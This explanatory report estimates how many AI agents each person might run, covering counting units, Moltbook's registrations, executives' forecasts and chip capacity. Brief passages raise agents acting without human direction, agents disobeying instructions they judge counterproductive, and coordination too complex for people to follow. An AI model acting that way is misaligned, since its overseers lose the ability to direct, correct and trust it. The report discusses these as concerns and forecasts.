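# Very large numbers of AI agents per person: computing capacity, supervision and accountability

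## What an AI agent is and how a person's agents are counted

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of giving one answer. For example, an agent can find a hotel, book a room and send the hotel a message that a chatbot would only draft. Several technology executives expect each person to direct hundreds, thousands or even millions of agents, and to get new software on demand. Whether people could still supervise that many agents, meaning understand, direct, correct and stop them, depends on computing capacity, cost, human attention and the law. It also depends on what is being counted, because a person can own a thousand agents while none of them is running.

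### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This learning is called training, and running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. The text the model is given at each step is its context, which for an agent includes its earlier actions and their results. A model on its own can only return text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that an ordinary program runs when the model outputs a request for them, such as searching the web, changing a file or making a payment.

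Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the resulting loop in its developer documentation. Suppose, for example, that a traveller asks for a four-day trip to Lisbon in May for two people, for under 1,200 euros. The program around the model sends it this request and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a call to the calendar tool. The program runs the tool, adds the free dates to the context and runs the model again. The model then requests a flight search and a hotel search, which can run at the same time because neither changes anything. The flights cost too much, so the model requests a new search with later dates, and then a room reservation. A reservation does change something, so the traveller can set the program to wait for her approval before making it. The loop ends when the model outputs an itinerary with no tool call.

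GitHub's coding agent works the same way, and GitHub calls the program's role "purely mechanical". The program runs whatever tool the model's output names, then calls the model again. It stops only when an output contains no tool call or when it reaches a limit the user has set on steps or spending.

An agent's context grows with every step. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, estimate that the full history of a conversation is about 100,000 tokens. When the context nears its limit, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the traveller wrote at the start that she will not fly before nine in the morning, the agent could lose that instruction during a long search.

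Larger jobs can go to several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and assigns the pieces to others, called subagents. For the Lisbon trip, an orchestrator might start one subagent for flights, another for hotels and another for museum opening hours, each with its own loop and context. In Anthropic's software, a subagent returns only its final response, so the orchestrator's context grows by a summary rather than the whole record of the search. This saves space, but the traveller will not learn which flights the subagent rejected unless she checks that record.

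Researchers define "AI agent" differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals, change its surroundings directly and handle loosely specified tasks, which in practice meant at least three tool calls without help. It also had to be commercially or publicly important and generally available. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified. These 30 agents are products, and each can have a great many copies running at once.

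### Four ways of counting

The investor and engineer Rohit Krishnan said in Axios' *The bot population bomb* that serious use of agents would bring the world to a trillion of them "very quickly". That is 125 for each of the world's eight billion people. How much computing and attention they would take depends on which of at least four things the trillion refers to.

The number of agents a person has could mean the number of configurations created. In OpenClaw's documentation, an agent is a workspace folder with its own settings, login details and chat history, and a single typed command adds another. An agent in this sense stays on disk even when nothing is running. The Japanese group SoftBank counted agents this way when it reported 2.5 million of them.

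Counting registered accounts can give yet another number. A website or an employer's computer system may hold an account for each agent, and the account remains after its owner stops using the agent. One configuration can have accounts on several services, and a person without an agent can sometimes open an account in an agent's name.

Concurrent agents are agents running at the same moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a screen that lists all of a user's sessions by state, with those that need the user at the top. The total number of sessions is the number of agents the person has, and the number of sessions at work is how many are running concurrently. Estimates of how many agents the world's chips could support, such as the one by the research group Epoch AI, refer to concurrent agents.

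Agent-hours measure the total running time of a set of agents. Ten agents that run for six minutes each add up to one agent-hour, as does one agent that runs for sixty minutes. Agent-hours are not interchangeable with the hours of human labour in economic statistics, though the units are similar. The research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. As Anthropic points out, those five hours measure how difficult the tasks are for a human, and the model's own running time may be much shorter.

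The traveller with an orchestrator and three subagents had four concurrent agents for the few minutes of her search. Afterwards she had none running and perhaps one saved configuration, and she had used a few agent-minutes in total.

### From agents held to agents running

The link between these counts is the active share, the fraction of the day during which an agent is actually running, including the seconds in which it waits for a tool:

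average concurrent agents = agents held × active share

If 1,000 agents are each active for one of the 1,440 minutes in a day, the active share is 1/1,440, or about 0.07%, and the average number of concurrent agents is 1,000/1,440, or about 0.7. Together they use less running time than one agent that runs continuously.

Real settings give higher shares. By default, an OpenClaw agent runs every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, then stops. The default interval is an hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. OpenClaw's documentation gives no typical length for these checks, but Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If OpenClaw's checks take as long, 48 checks a day add up to 36 minutes. OpenClaw cuts off a check after ten minutes unless the owner sets another limit, so 48 checks can take at most eight hours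 a day. The table applies these cases to a person who has 1,000 agents.

| What each of the 1,000 agents does | Minutes a day | Active share | Average running at once | Agent-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute of work a day | 1 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 17 |
| A 45-second check every hour | 18 | 1.25% | 12.5 | 300 |
| A 45-second check every half hour | 36 | 2.5% | 25 | 600 |
| A ten-minute check every half hour | 480 | 33% | 333 | 8,000 |
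| Continuous work | 1,440 | 100% | 1,000 | 24,000 |

The active share therefore matters as much as the number of agents, and it can change. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of work (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median hardly changed. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but users' hours are a poor guide to the active share, because an agent may sit idle while its user reads, and a user may keep five agents busy in the same hour.

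The formula also gives only an average. If all 1,000 agents do their one minute of work at nine in the morning, 1,000 run at once and none run for the rest of the day. The computers need enough capacity for that peak, and the owner has to deal with it too if the agents come back with questions.

### What Moltbook's 1.5 million agents were

The best-known agent count of 2026 measured registrations. OpenClaw, an agent program that became popular in January, usually runs on the user's own computer and calls on models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. On January 28 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for agents. Within days the site displayed a count of 1.5 million registered agents.

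In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security firm Wiz reported that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key that gave access to the entire database. The table of owners listed about 17,000 people. Dividing the 1,500,000 registered agents by 17,000 gives about 88 per owner.

Both figures in that division are uncertain. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple repeating script, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person sending messages by hand. The 88 is an average, so a few owners with scripts could account for much of it. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), linking an agent to a human operator was optional. If many agents had no recorded owner, more than 17,000 people ran the accounts and the true ratio was lower.

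Activity is a better guide than registrations. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and comments from its launch to October 6, 2026. They found that 184,909 agents had posted or commented, about 12% of the 1.5 million they counted as registered. Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* reported that Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents when Meta bought it in March, of which human creators had verified just under 200,000. The agents that had posted or commented make up less than 7% of that larger total. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

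These figures give a rough estimate of how many agents were running at once. Schlicht said that agents looked at the site about every 30 minutes. If each visit lasted 45 seconds, each agent was again running 2.5% of the time, so the 124,000 agents active in the busiest week come to about 3,100 running at any moment. On average, each of the 17,000 owners had 88 registered agents, about 7 active in that week and about 0.2 running at any moment. The last figure uses a running time taken from a coding tool and leaves out agents that read without posting. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the number running would still be a small fraction of the number registered.

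### The proposal for a census of agents

Moltbook's numbers became public because of a security hole, but no public count exists for agents in general. *The Invisible Economy* (Chopra, 2025) proposed creating one. Chopra, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects tens of billions of agents within a decade and notes that official statistics do not cover them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring what agents can do or their economic effect. The Census Bureau records where people live but will not record how agents affect where people work, learn and receive services. A planner can look up the number of software engineers in North Carolina, but the number of coding agents working beside them is unknown.

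An "agentic census" would identify agents, list their capabilities and track which human skills they use. Researchers would then combine these data with ordinary census data to simulate whole populations and see how a change in one industry affects nearby shops and housing. Chopra's team began this work in Project Iceberg, which produced estimates for all 50 US states. The estimate for North Carolina was $12.8 billion of economic activity and 116,000 workers under potential pressure from automation. These figures measure what agents might do, not how many are at work in the state.

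A population census can rely on each person remaining one person all year and usually having an address. Chopra recognises that agents would need some equivalent of an address, but does not say what unit a census of them should count. Counting registrations would repeat Moltbook's error on a national scale, whereas agent-hours, broken down by task, could at least be compared with statistics of hours worked.

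Chopra worries mainly that without a public census, only the companies that build agents will have the data. Those companies see more than governments do, but their view is also incomplete. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it is the company's own product. Other firms' agents use its models through a programming interface, where Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests come from the same agent. It therefore studied about a million tool calls individually, and in such data one agent making 500 calls is hard to distinguish from 500 agents making one call each.

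*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available tools built to the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Using downloads as a proxy for use, it found that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This is good evidence that agents are acting more, but it does not show how many agents there are, because a tool can be downloaded without any agent ever calling it.

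### Agents and the apps they leave behind

An app that an agent writes must not be counted as an agent, because it remains after the agent has finished its loop and stopped. The app is ordinary code that can run for years, and it uses inference only if it calls a model itself. If the Lisbon traveller asks for a small program that converts prices and tracks her spending, she will still have it on the plane home, when no agent is running.

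Moltbook was itself such an app. Schlicht said publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code", and that AI had built the site from his architectural plan. Once the code was in place, the site kept running with a database that lacked the rules that should have restricted access. People at Wiz noticed the mistake, and they and Moltbook needed several rounds of repairs over about three hours to close the gaps.

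Apps remain after the agents that built them stop running, so they accumulate. An agent that works one hour a day and finishes one small app each time counts as an average of 0.04 concurrent agents over a year, but it leaves 365 apps. Stein's data suggest that agents already write software on a large scale. The share of new servers (small programs that make tools available to agents) with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A person who stopped all her agents would still have to find and switch off whatever they had built.

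## Why some people expect thousands or millions of agents each

Most of the well-known forecasts come from the heads of companies that sell agents or the chips and data centres agents run on. Their figures range from five or ten agents per person to millions, partly because they disagree and partly because they are counting different things.

### The forecasts

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had "at least ten agents" in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and that he expected to work with millions, though he gave no date. The agents would send exceptions, notifications and requests for instructions to a new kind of inbox. Nadella said that in the late 1980s he would have pictured a million documents on his desk as a million sheets of paper, yet people now have that many files. The comparison fits having millions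 of agents available better than running them all at once, because nearly all of those files stay closed on any given day.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, estimated that replacing one employee would take about 1,000 agents, because "employees have complex thought processes", according to heise's *Softbank*, a report on a customer event in July 2025. He said SoftBank would put its first billion agents to work that year, at 40 yen a month each. Trillions would follow, and most agents would work for other agents.

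A year later Son forecast 100 trillion agents by 2040, or 12,500 for each of the world's eight billion people. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* noted that he offered no model behind the number. In his forecast, the agents would decide, act and communicate without human direction. Son also said that AI data centres would need three terawatts of power by 2040. That is 0.03 watts per agent, compared with about ten for an LED bulb. Either nearly all of the agents would be idle at any moment, or computing would have to become far more efficient.

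Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a lower figure of 100 agents per employee. He hopes that in ten years Nvidia will have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents (Angelo, 2026, *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future*). Huang said that the agents would work "around the clock", so all 100 would be running at once. A person with 1,000 agents that each make a 45-second check every half hour would have only 25 running at once on average, so Huang's 100 agents could need more computing capacity.

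Marc Benioff of Salesforce, which sells software and agents to businesses, has named a figure of one billion agents, or one for every eight people. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab expects billions or trillions, but in Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* he gives each person only "five or 10 agents". The others belong to organisations, cities, cars, fridges and baseball teams. Ten agents for each of eight billion people make 80 billion, so in a network of a trillion, more than nine in ten would belong to something other than a person. Raskar is working towards an open, decentralised network of agents, though he thinks corporations are much more likely to end up in control. *What can we learn from a billion agents?*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, similarly estimates ten or more agents per person and 60 billion in all within a decade.

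| Forecaster | Agents per person | By when | What the forecaster's organisation offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, February 2025 | Millions | No date | Copilot and cloud computing |
| Son, July 2025 | 1,000 per employee replaced | First billion in 2025 | Computing and agent services |
| Son, July 2026 | 12,500, undirected | 2040 | The same, plus a stake in OpenAI costing over $60 billion by the end of 2026 |
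| Huang, March 2026 | 100 | 2036 | AI chips and a toolkit for building agents |
| Benioff | 0.125 (one billion in all) | – | Agents for businesses |
| Raskar | 5 to 10 | Perhaps 2, 5 or 10 years | Research on an open network for agents |

A commercial interest can influence which unit a forecast uses, though it does not make the forecast wrong. Fortune (2025) remarked that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, which helps anyone who claims to sell one. A company that counts saved configurations can reach a billion much sooner than one that counts running agents. Nadella himself warned against getting carried away by supply, and said he watches Microsoft's revenue from inference to see whether demand is real. Inference revenue is a sounder measure of demand than any count of agents, because customers pay for inference only when a model runs.

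### The argument behind the numbers

None of the forecasters sets out a complete argument, but their remarks fit together into one with four premises:

1. Running an agent becomes cheap. The supply of chips and the price of tokens bear on this.
2. Work divides into pieces that many agents can do at the same time. Experiments that compare teams of agents with single agents bear on this.
3. People have a large stock of unmet wants, so when agents get cheaper, people use more of them instead of saving the money. Records of actual use bear on this.
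4. Directing an agent takes less effort than doing the work. Studies of supervision, monitoring and failures bear on this, and so do the rules on identity and liability, because all of these affect how much an owner has to check.

If all four hold, people will keep adding agents until they run out of things they want done.

Nadella based his argument that lower prices raise demand on Jevons' paradox, which holds that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption by making it cheaper. He said Microsoft sold only a few copies of its database software in India, but its cloud business there became far larger once customers could pay for what they used. Patel doubted that price was the obstacle. Tokens already cost him so little, he said, that he would rather pay a hundred times more for a smarter model. Nadella replied that models have to become both better and cheaper.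 If Patel is right, falling prices will not lead people to use many more agents until the agents can do more of what people want.

The third premise also assumes that more activity satisfies more wants. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, questioned this in AI Frontiers' *AI Companies Want to Give You a New Job* (2025). He said email made communication far more efficient than letters and telephone calls, yet productivity statistics show only a blip: "The more emails I write, the more emails I get back." Agents could likewise create work for one another. A thousand agents that answer other people's agents would raise the number of agents per person without giving their owner much. Frey also expected people who manage many streams of work to spread themselves too thin and do a mediocre job on most of them.

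The fourth premise has to be much stronger for a million agents than for ten. In an eight-hour day, an owner has about 29 seconds for each of 1,000 agents, or 0.03 seconds for each of a million. Even if directing work is easier than doing it, nearly all of the agents must need nothing from their owner on nearly every day. Nadella's inbox is meant to make this possible by showing the owner only exceptions, though that may not amount to real supervision.

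*What can we learn from a billion agents?* accepts that people's capacity to understand and guide agents will stay fixed as the number of agents grows. It proposes that agents coordinate through shared rules, which could produce good results even if they are too complex for people to understand. This would make very large numbers of agents possible, but people would lose part of their ability to supervise them because they would no longer understand what the agents do.

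Companies already find that directing agents takes work. *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) describes a new job at Salesforce and other large organisations, the agent manager, who is responsible for how agents learn, perform and work safely alongside people. Son's forecast for 2040 does not depend on the fourth premise, because cheap agents, divisible work and unmet wants could produce trillions of agents whether or not anyone directs them.

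### The parallel argument about apps

Software has long been expensive to write, so a program had to serve many people or stay in use for years. If an agent can write one for almost nothing, a program that serves one person once becomes worth making, and each person will end up with many of them. Thomas Paul Mann of the software company Raycast has predicted that within three years, up to half the software on a person's computer will be apps they made themselves. That share could still be a small number of programs, since on a computer with sixty it would be at most thirty.

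Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* put Mann's prediction to Amjad Masad, whose company, Replit, sells an agent that builds apps from typed descriptions. Replit itself has cancelled or cut back most of the analytics products it used to buy, because employees had built tools that worked better for them. One of its engineers built a replacement for GitHub, the service where programmers store and share code, because GitHub was often down.

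Upkeep is the weak point in this argument. Masad said that some of Replit's customers build an app, see other people start using it, and then end up working as full-time developers on top of their jobs. His solution is another agent that collects feedback and maintains the app, while the owner swipes left or right on each proposed feature. If he is right, more apps will require more agents, and each app will still need small decisions from its owner. Masad also believes security is no longer a big reason to buy software instead of building it. Moltbook's open database is a counterexample from the same year.

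Masad expects that in three years people will use fewer apps and more agents that operate the apps for them, a change that could hurt his own business. Nadella expects "the greatest explosion of apps, they'll be called agents". If Nadella is right, part of the growth in the number of agents will come from calling apps agents.

### SoftBank's 2.5 million agents

In June 2025 SoftBank Corp., the SoftBank group's telecommunications company, showed its staff how to build an AI agent in ten minutes and asked each of them to make 100 by the end of August. In SoftBank's *AI Agents Will Create True Value as “Digital Labor”*, chief executive Junichi Miyakawa said that 20,000 employees had made 900,000 agents in six weeks. The company then claimed to lead the world in the number of agents. SoftBank later reported that the total had passed 2.5 million by the end of August. If the same 20,000 people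 made them all, they averaged about 125 agents each, which would take about 21 hours per person at ten minutes an agent.

The 2.5 million agents counted by August were 0.25% of the billion Son had spoken of for that year. The comparison is imperfect because the count covers only one company in the group and stops four months before the end of the year, but the later account, from mid-December, still gives the August total. The group's official aim was also much vaguer than Son's. In its annual report, SoftBank Group promised "one of the world's largest AI agents", in the singular, by the end of 2025.

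SoftBank's account gives no figure for how many of the 2.5 million agents people went on to use, but it does report a survey with 9,207 responses. Nearly 90% of employees said they understood generative AI better, and about 80% could picture using it in their future work. One wrote that the next step was to make "higher-quality agents". SoftBank wanted to make its staff familiar with AI, and the exercise seems to have achieved that. It is weak evidence for the forecasts, however, because employees were creating agents to meet a quota. It shows that creating an agent takes little effort, but not that an employee has work for 125 of them. The consulting firm McKinsey had about 25,000 agents and 40,000 employees in early 2026, by its chief executive's count, or fewer than one agent per employee.

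### Always-on personal agents

Agents that people pay for are better evidence of demand. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Each dot has its own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*), so it does not depend on its owner's machine. According to *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (International Business Times, 2026), dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and users can message them through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams.

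OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot does without being asked. It can spot an increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It can notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, start a refund request. It can also watch websites for apartments that fit the owner's budget. AI Frontiers reported that when Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to get a list of London flats from an agent in early 2025, it clicked around random websites in a loop.

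OpenAI's Dots compete with Meta's Muse, Grok Bot from Elon Musk's xAI and an assistant from the startup Instinct, and the companies are still working out how to afford them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots began with Pro subscribers, who pay $100 a month, partly because Dots need so much computing. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan, after it began sending some tasks to cheaper models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that, according to OpenAI, one newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the original model on harder everyday tasks.

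Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by November. But Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and Wright (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok* that he appeared to have tightened the weekly limit on tokens. The first premise has some support, since costs are falling quickly, but in late 2026 companies were still rationing agents to customers who had far fewer than a thousand.

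### One agent or many

OpenAI's announcement refers to "your dot", though Altman expects teams of dots to work for each user eventually. The singular fits a rival view that each person needs one capable agent, which calls on others when necessary, and its owner needn't care how many. In an example of Raskar's that Walsh retells, many agents take part but the user deals with only one. A 70-year-old pre-diabetic woman in rural India tells her agent that she wants to attend a festival in a nearby city. It buys her train ticket, bargains for a hotel room within walking distance of a clinic and arranges meals that suit her condition.

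The number of agents behind that one is partly a choice of software design. The Lisbon traveller had four agents, but a single agent could have run the same searches one after another. A single agent can also do a lot of work. Angelo reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had one agent look for better ways to train a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

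One reply is that the number of agents still matters to people other than the owner, because every subagent uses tokens and somebody has to supply the chips. The hotel's agent is also not an extension of the woman's agent, because it has a different principal (the person or organisation it acts for) and negotiates for a higher price. An owner may also have good reason to keep agents separate. If one agent reads messages from strangers and a different one can make payments, a fraudulent message cannot directly cause a payment.

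These replies justify counting running agents, tokens and principals. They do not support the idea that a person will direct thousands of agents, because in this arrangement the person directs one agent, which directs the rest. The person must then decide whether to trust the top agent's account of what the others did, and the top agent may have seen only their summaries.

### Whether a firm is a set of commands

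Patel compared commanding the coming fleets of agents to Nadella's position running a company of about 200,000 employees, and hoped that more people would get to have that experience. A reader of the newsletter Hyperdimensional objected to this picture of a chief executive commanding a vast, obedient fleet. People in the middle of an organisation pass orders down, but they also interpret the firm's goals in light of local conditions, settle conflicts between those goals, and supply the disagreement that leads to new ideas. Obedient agents would carry out a bad plan faster. Another reader had the opposite worry, that agents able to do mid-level administrative work might not reliably obey instructions they judged counterproductive.

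Masad calls a chief executive "a kind of glorified router" who spends much of the day moving information from one person to another. At Replit, an internal bot now answers questions by searching the company's documents, databases and code, and Masad expects the firm to become less like a hierarchy and more like a network. He told AI Frontiers in 2025 that agents would let each person do the job of 100 people. By Replit's own count, the code each engineer ships nearly tripled in six months with no loss of quality, a large gain but far less than a hundredfold.

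Routing is also only part of what the first reader described. Masad says that Replit's engineers now debate a lot and spend much of their time at the whiteboard, so the useful disagreement still takes place between people. A person with a thousand agents and no colleagues would have to get that disagreement from the agents or do without it. Hyperdimensional's author, replying to a different comment, expected people to supervise agents and deal with unusual cases. On that view, the number of agents a person can direct depends on how often unusual cases arise and how long each takes to resolve.

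## How many agents the world's computers can run at once

The supply of chips limits how many agents can run at once, however many a person could direct. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on an efficient model, or 0.23 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. On today's most capable models, the same hardware could run only 30 to 170 million, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), which reports on the same research. Epoch AI published both. The figures differ so much because an agent on a large model takes up much more of a chip's time and memory than an agent on an efficient one.

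### How a chip serves many agents

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. AI chips keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast but scarce. Large models run on many chips that work together as one machine.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent has just received the results of its flight search. The agent's input now consists of her request, its earlier actions and the new results. The chip first processes all the input tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. For each token, it computes "keys" and "values" that it will need when processing later tokens, and stores them in memory as the KV cache. Without the cache, the chip would have to reprocess the whole context for every token of output.

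In the next stage, called decode, the chip generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the chip reads the weights and the agent's whole KV cache from memory, then adds an entry for the new token to the cache.

Serving one agent at a time would waste most of a chip's computing capacity during decode, because reading the weights takes far longer than one agent's arithmetic. Operators therefore combine requests into batches, which may contain hundreds of agents. At each step, the chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for every agent in the batch. The traveller's agent shares the weights with the others, but the chip must store and read a separate KV cache for it. As the agents' contexts grow, fewer agents fit in memory and each step takes longer.

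When the agent calls a tool, its output stops but its cache still takes up memory. If the operator keeps the cache, the next prefill covers only the new tokens, such as the hotel prices the tool returned. If the operator deletes the cache to make room, the chip must process the whole context again. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that long conversations take up so much high-bandwidth memory that operators have to move some caches to ordinary memory or disks.

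### Epoch AI's model of the token supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model at the time, and its trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. The chips were Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, from its Blackwell generation, in racks of 72. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks' worth by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

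A chip can do the arithmetic for one agent's prefill while it reads memory for another agent's decode. The time for a batch is therefore roughly whichever of the two takes longer:

time for a batch = the larger of computing time and memory time

Take a GB200 rack that serves B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. In milliseconds, the two times are roughly:

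computing time = 1.5 × B

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B

Almost all of the 869 milliseconds goes to reading the weights a thousand times, once for each output token. Each request adds half a millisecond for reading its own KV cache and 1.5 milliseconds for arithmetic.

With a single request, the rack takes about 870 milliseconds and writes about 1,150 tokens a second. With 100 requests, it takes 919 milliseconds and writes about 109,000 tokens a second. The gain from batching ends at about 869 requests, where the two times are equal at 1.3 seconds and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond that, adding requests makes each one slower without raising the total rate. With 25,000 tokens of input, the gain ends at about 130 requests.

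Real racks run slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. It also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. With these adjustments, a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second when contexts are short.

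The table gives results for all Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. The last column is the total divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI assumed users would accept.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens a second, all chips | Agents writing at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
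| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

A context sixteen times as long cuts the supply to one fortieth. One reason is that during prefill the chip compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input more than doubles the arithmetic. Another is that the cache grows in proportion to the context, and the chip has to read all of it for every token it writes. For Kimi K2.6, the cache takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000.

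An agent's context grows with every step, so the agent moves down this table as it works. Coding agents' requests average about 25,000 input tokens, which puts them in the middle row, but Epoch AI notes that long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. Most of that text is carried over from earlier steps. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, mostly from rereading earlier text, while humans accounted for 1.4 trillion.

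The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a well-run service, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange with a full prefill. An agent that takes 200 steps and keeps its cache needs far less arithmetic than 200 separate requests of the same length, though it still has to store the long cache and read it for every token.

### Measuring agents per megawatt

A benchmark can measure how many agents a system supports without estimating each of these computing requirements separately. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that adds simulated agents to a system until it can no longer serve them all at a set speed.

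Each simulated agent replays a recorded session of a real coding agent working on problems in public software. Sessions run for up to 200 turns, and the input for each request ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, averaging about 27,000. After each tool call, the replay pauses for about as long as that kind of tool usually takes. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the median pause is about one second and the longest is five. Operators may use the same techniques as in normal service, including keeping KV caches between steps.

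The system also has to meet targets for speed. The launch results used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, at three levels of service:

| Output speed per agent | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens a second | 3 seconds |

Three quarters of requests must reach the output speed, and 95% must start within the permitted wait. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows down the limit by repeatedly trying the midpoint. For example, if a system passes with 8 agents and fails with 16, the test tries 12. The highest number that passes is the system's capacity. Artificial Analysis divides this number by the power the chips draw to get agents per megawatt.

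Nvidia's GB300 racks led the results. The news site Forkast reported that they can run 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reported 61,400 agents per megawatt and 57.5 per chip, compared with 2,600 per megawatt and 1.4 per chip for Nvidia's older H200 chip. The 61,400 figure is probably for 60 tokens a second, since a system that serves each agent faster can serve fewer of them. At 57.5 agents per chip, a 72-chip rack runs about 4,100 agents.

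The GB300's lead over the H200 may overstate the difference between the chips. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and thinks it may have more room for improvement. The figures per megawatt also leave out power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, so a data centre would run fewer agents on each megawatt it buys. On the other hand, the pauses in the test are short. An agent that waits an hour for a reply from a hotel needs no computation meanwhile, and if the operator moves the agent's cache out of high-bandwidth memory, other agents can use that memory.

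These results agree fairly well with Epoch AI's calculation. The middle row of its table shows 6 billion tokens a second from 3.4 million chips, or about 50 agents per chip if each agent runs at 35 tokens a second. The agreement is partly luck, because AgentPerf used a different model, a different speed and cached contexts. But it suggests that about 50 agents per chip is the right order of magnitude for a large open model on 2026 hardware.

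Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. Under its current methodology, it runs fixed numbers of agents and plots a system's total output and input against the speed each agent gets. This is more useful for comparing systems at many speeds, but it no longer produces a single maximum number of agents, so the June results are still the most direct figures of their kind. Newer hardware will support more agents. Nvidia measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on its next system, Vera Rubin, compared with the GB300, at 160 tokens a second for each user. The gain could be smaller at the lower speeds that are enough for background agents.

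### From memory shipments to a population of agents

In October 2026 Epoch AI extended this reasoning from the chips already sold to those that manufacturers could build by the end of 2027. Li and Bye started from high-bandwidth memory because the supply of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Their estimate has three steps:

1. Project how much of this memory manufacturers ship from 2025 through 2027.
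2. Convert it into the number of GB300 chips, or chips of equal performance, that it is enough for. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes would supply about 3.5 million of them.
3. Multiply the number of chips by the number of agents that one chip can run at once.

Li and Bye count each continuously running model session as one agent. The calculation gives about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the low end of the range, with 30 to 60 million according to Stewart.

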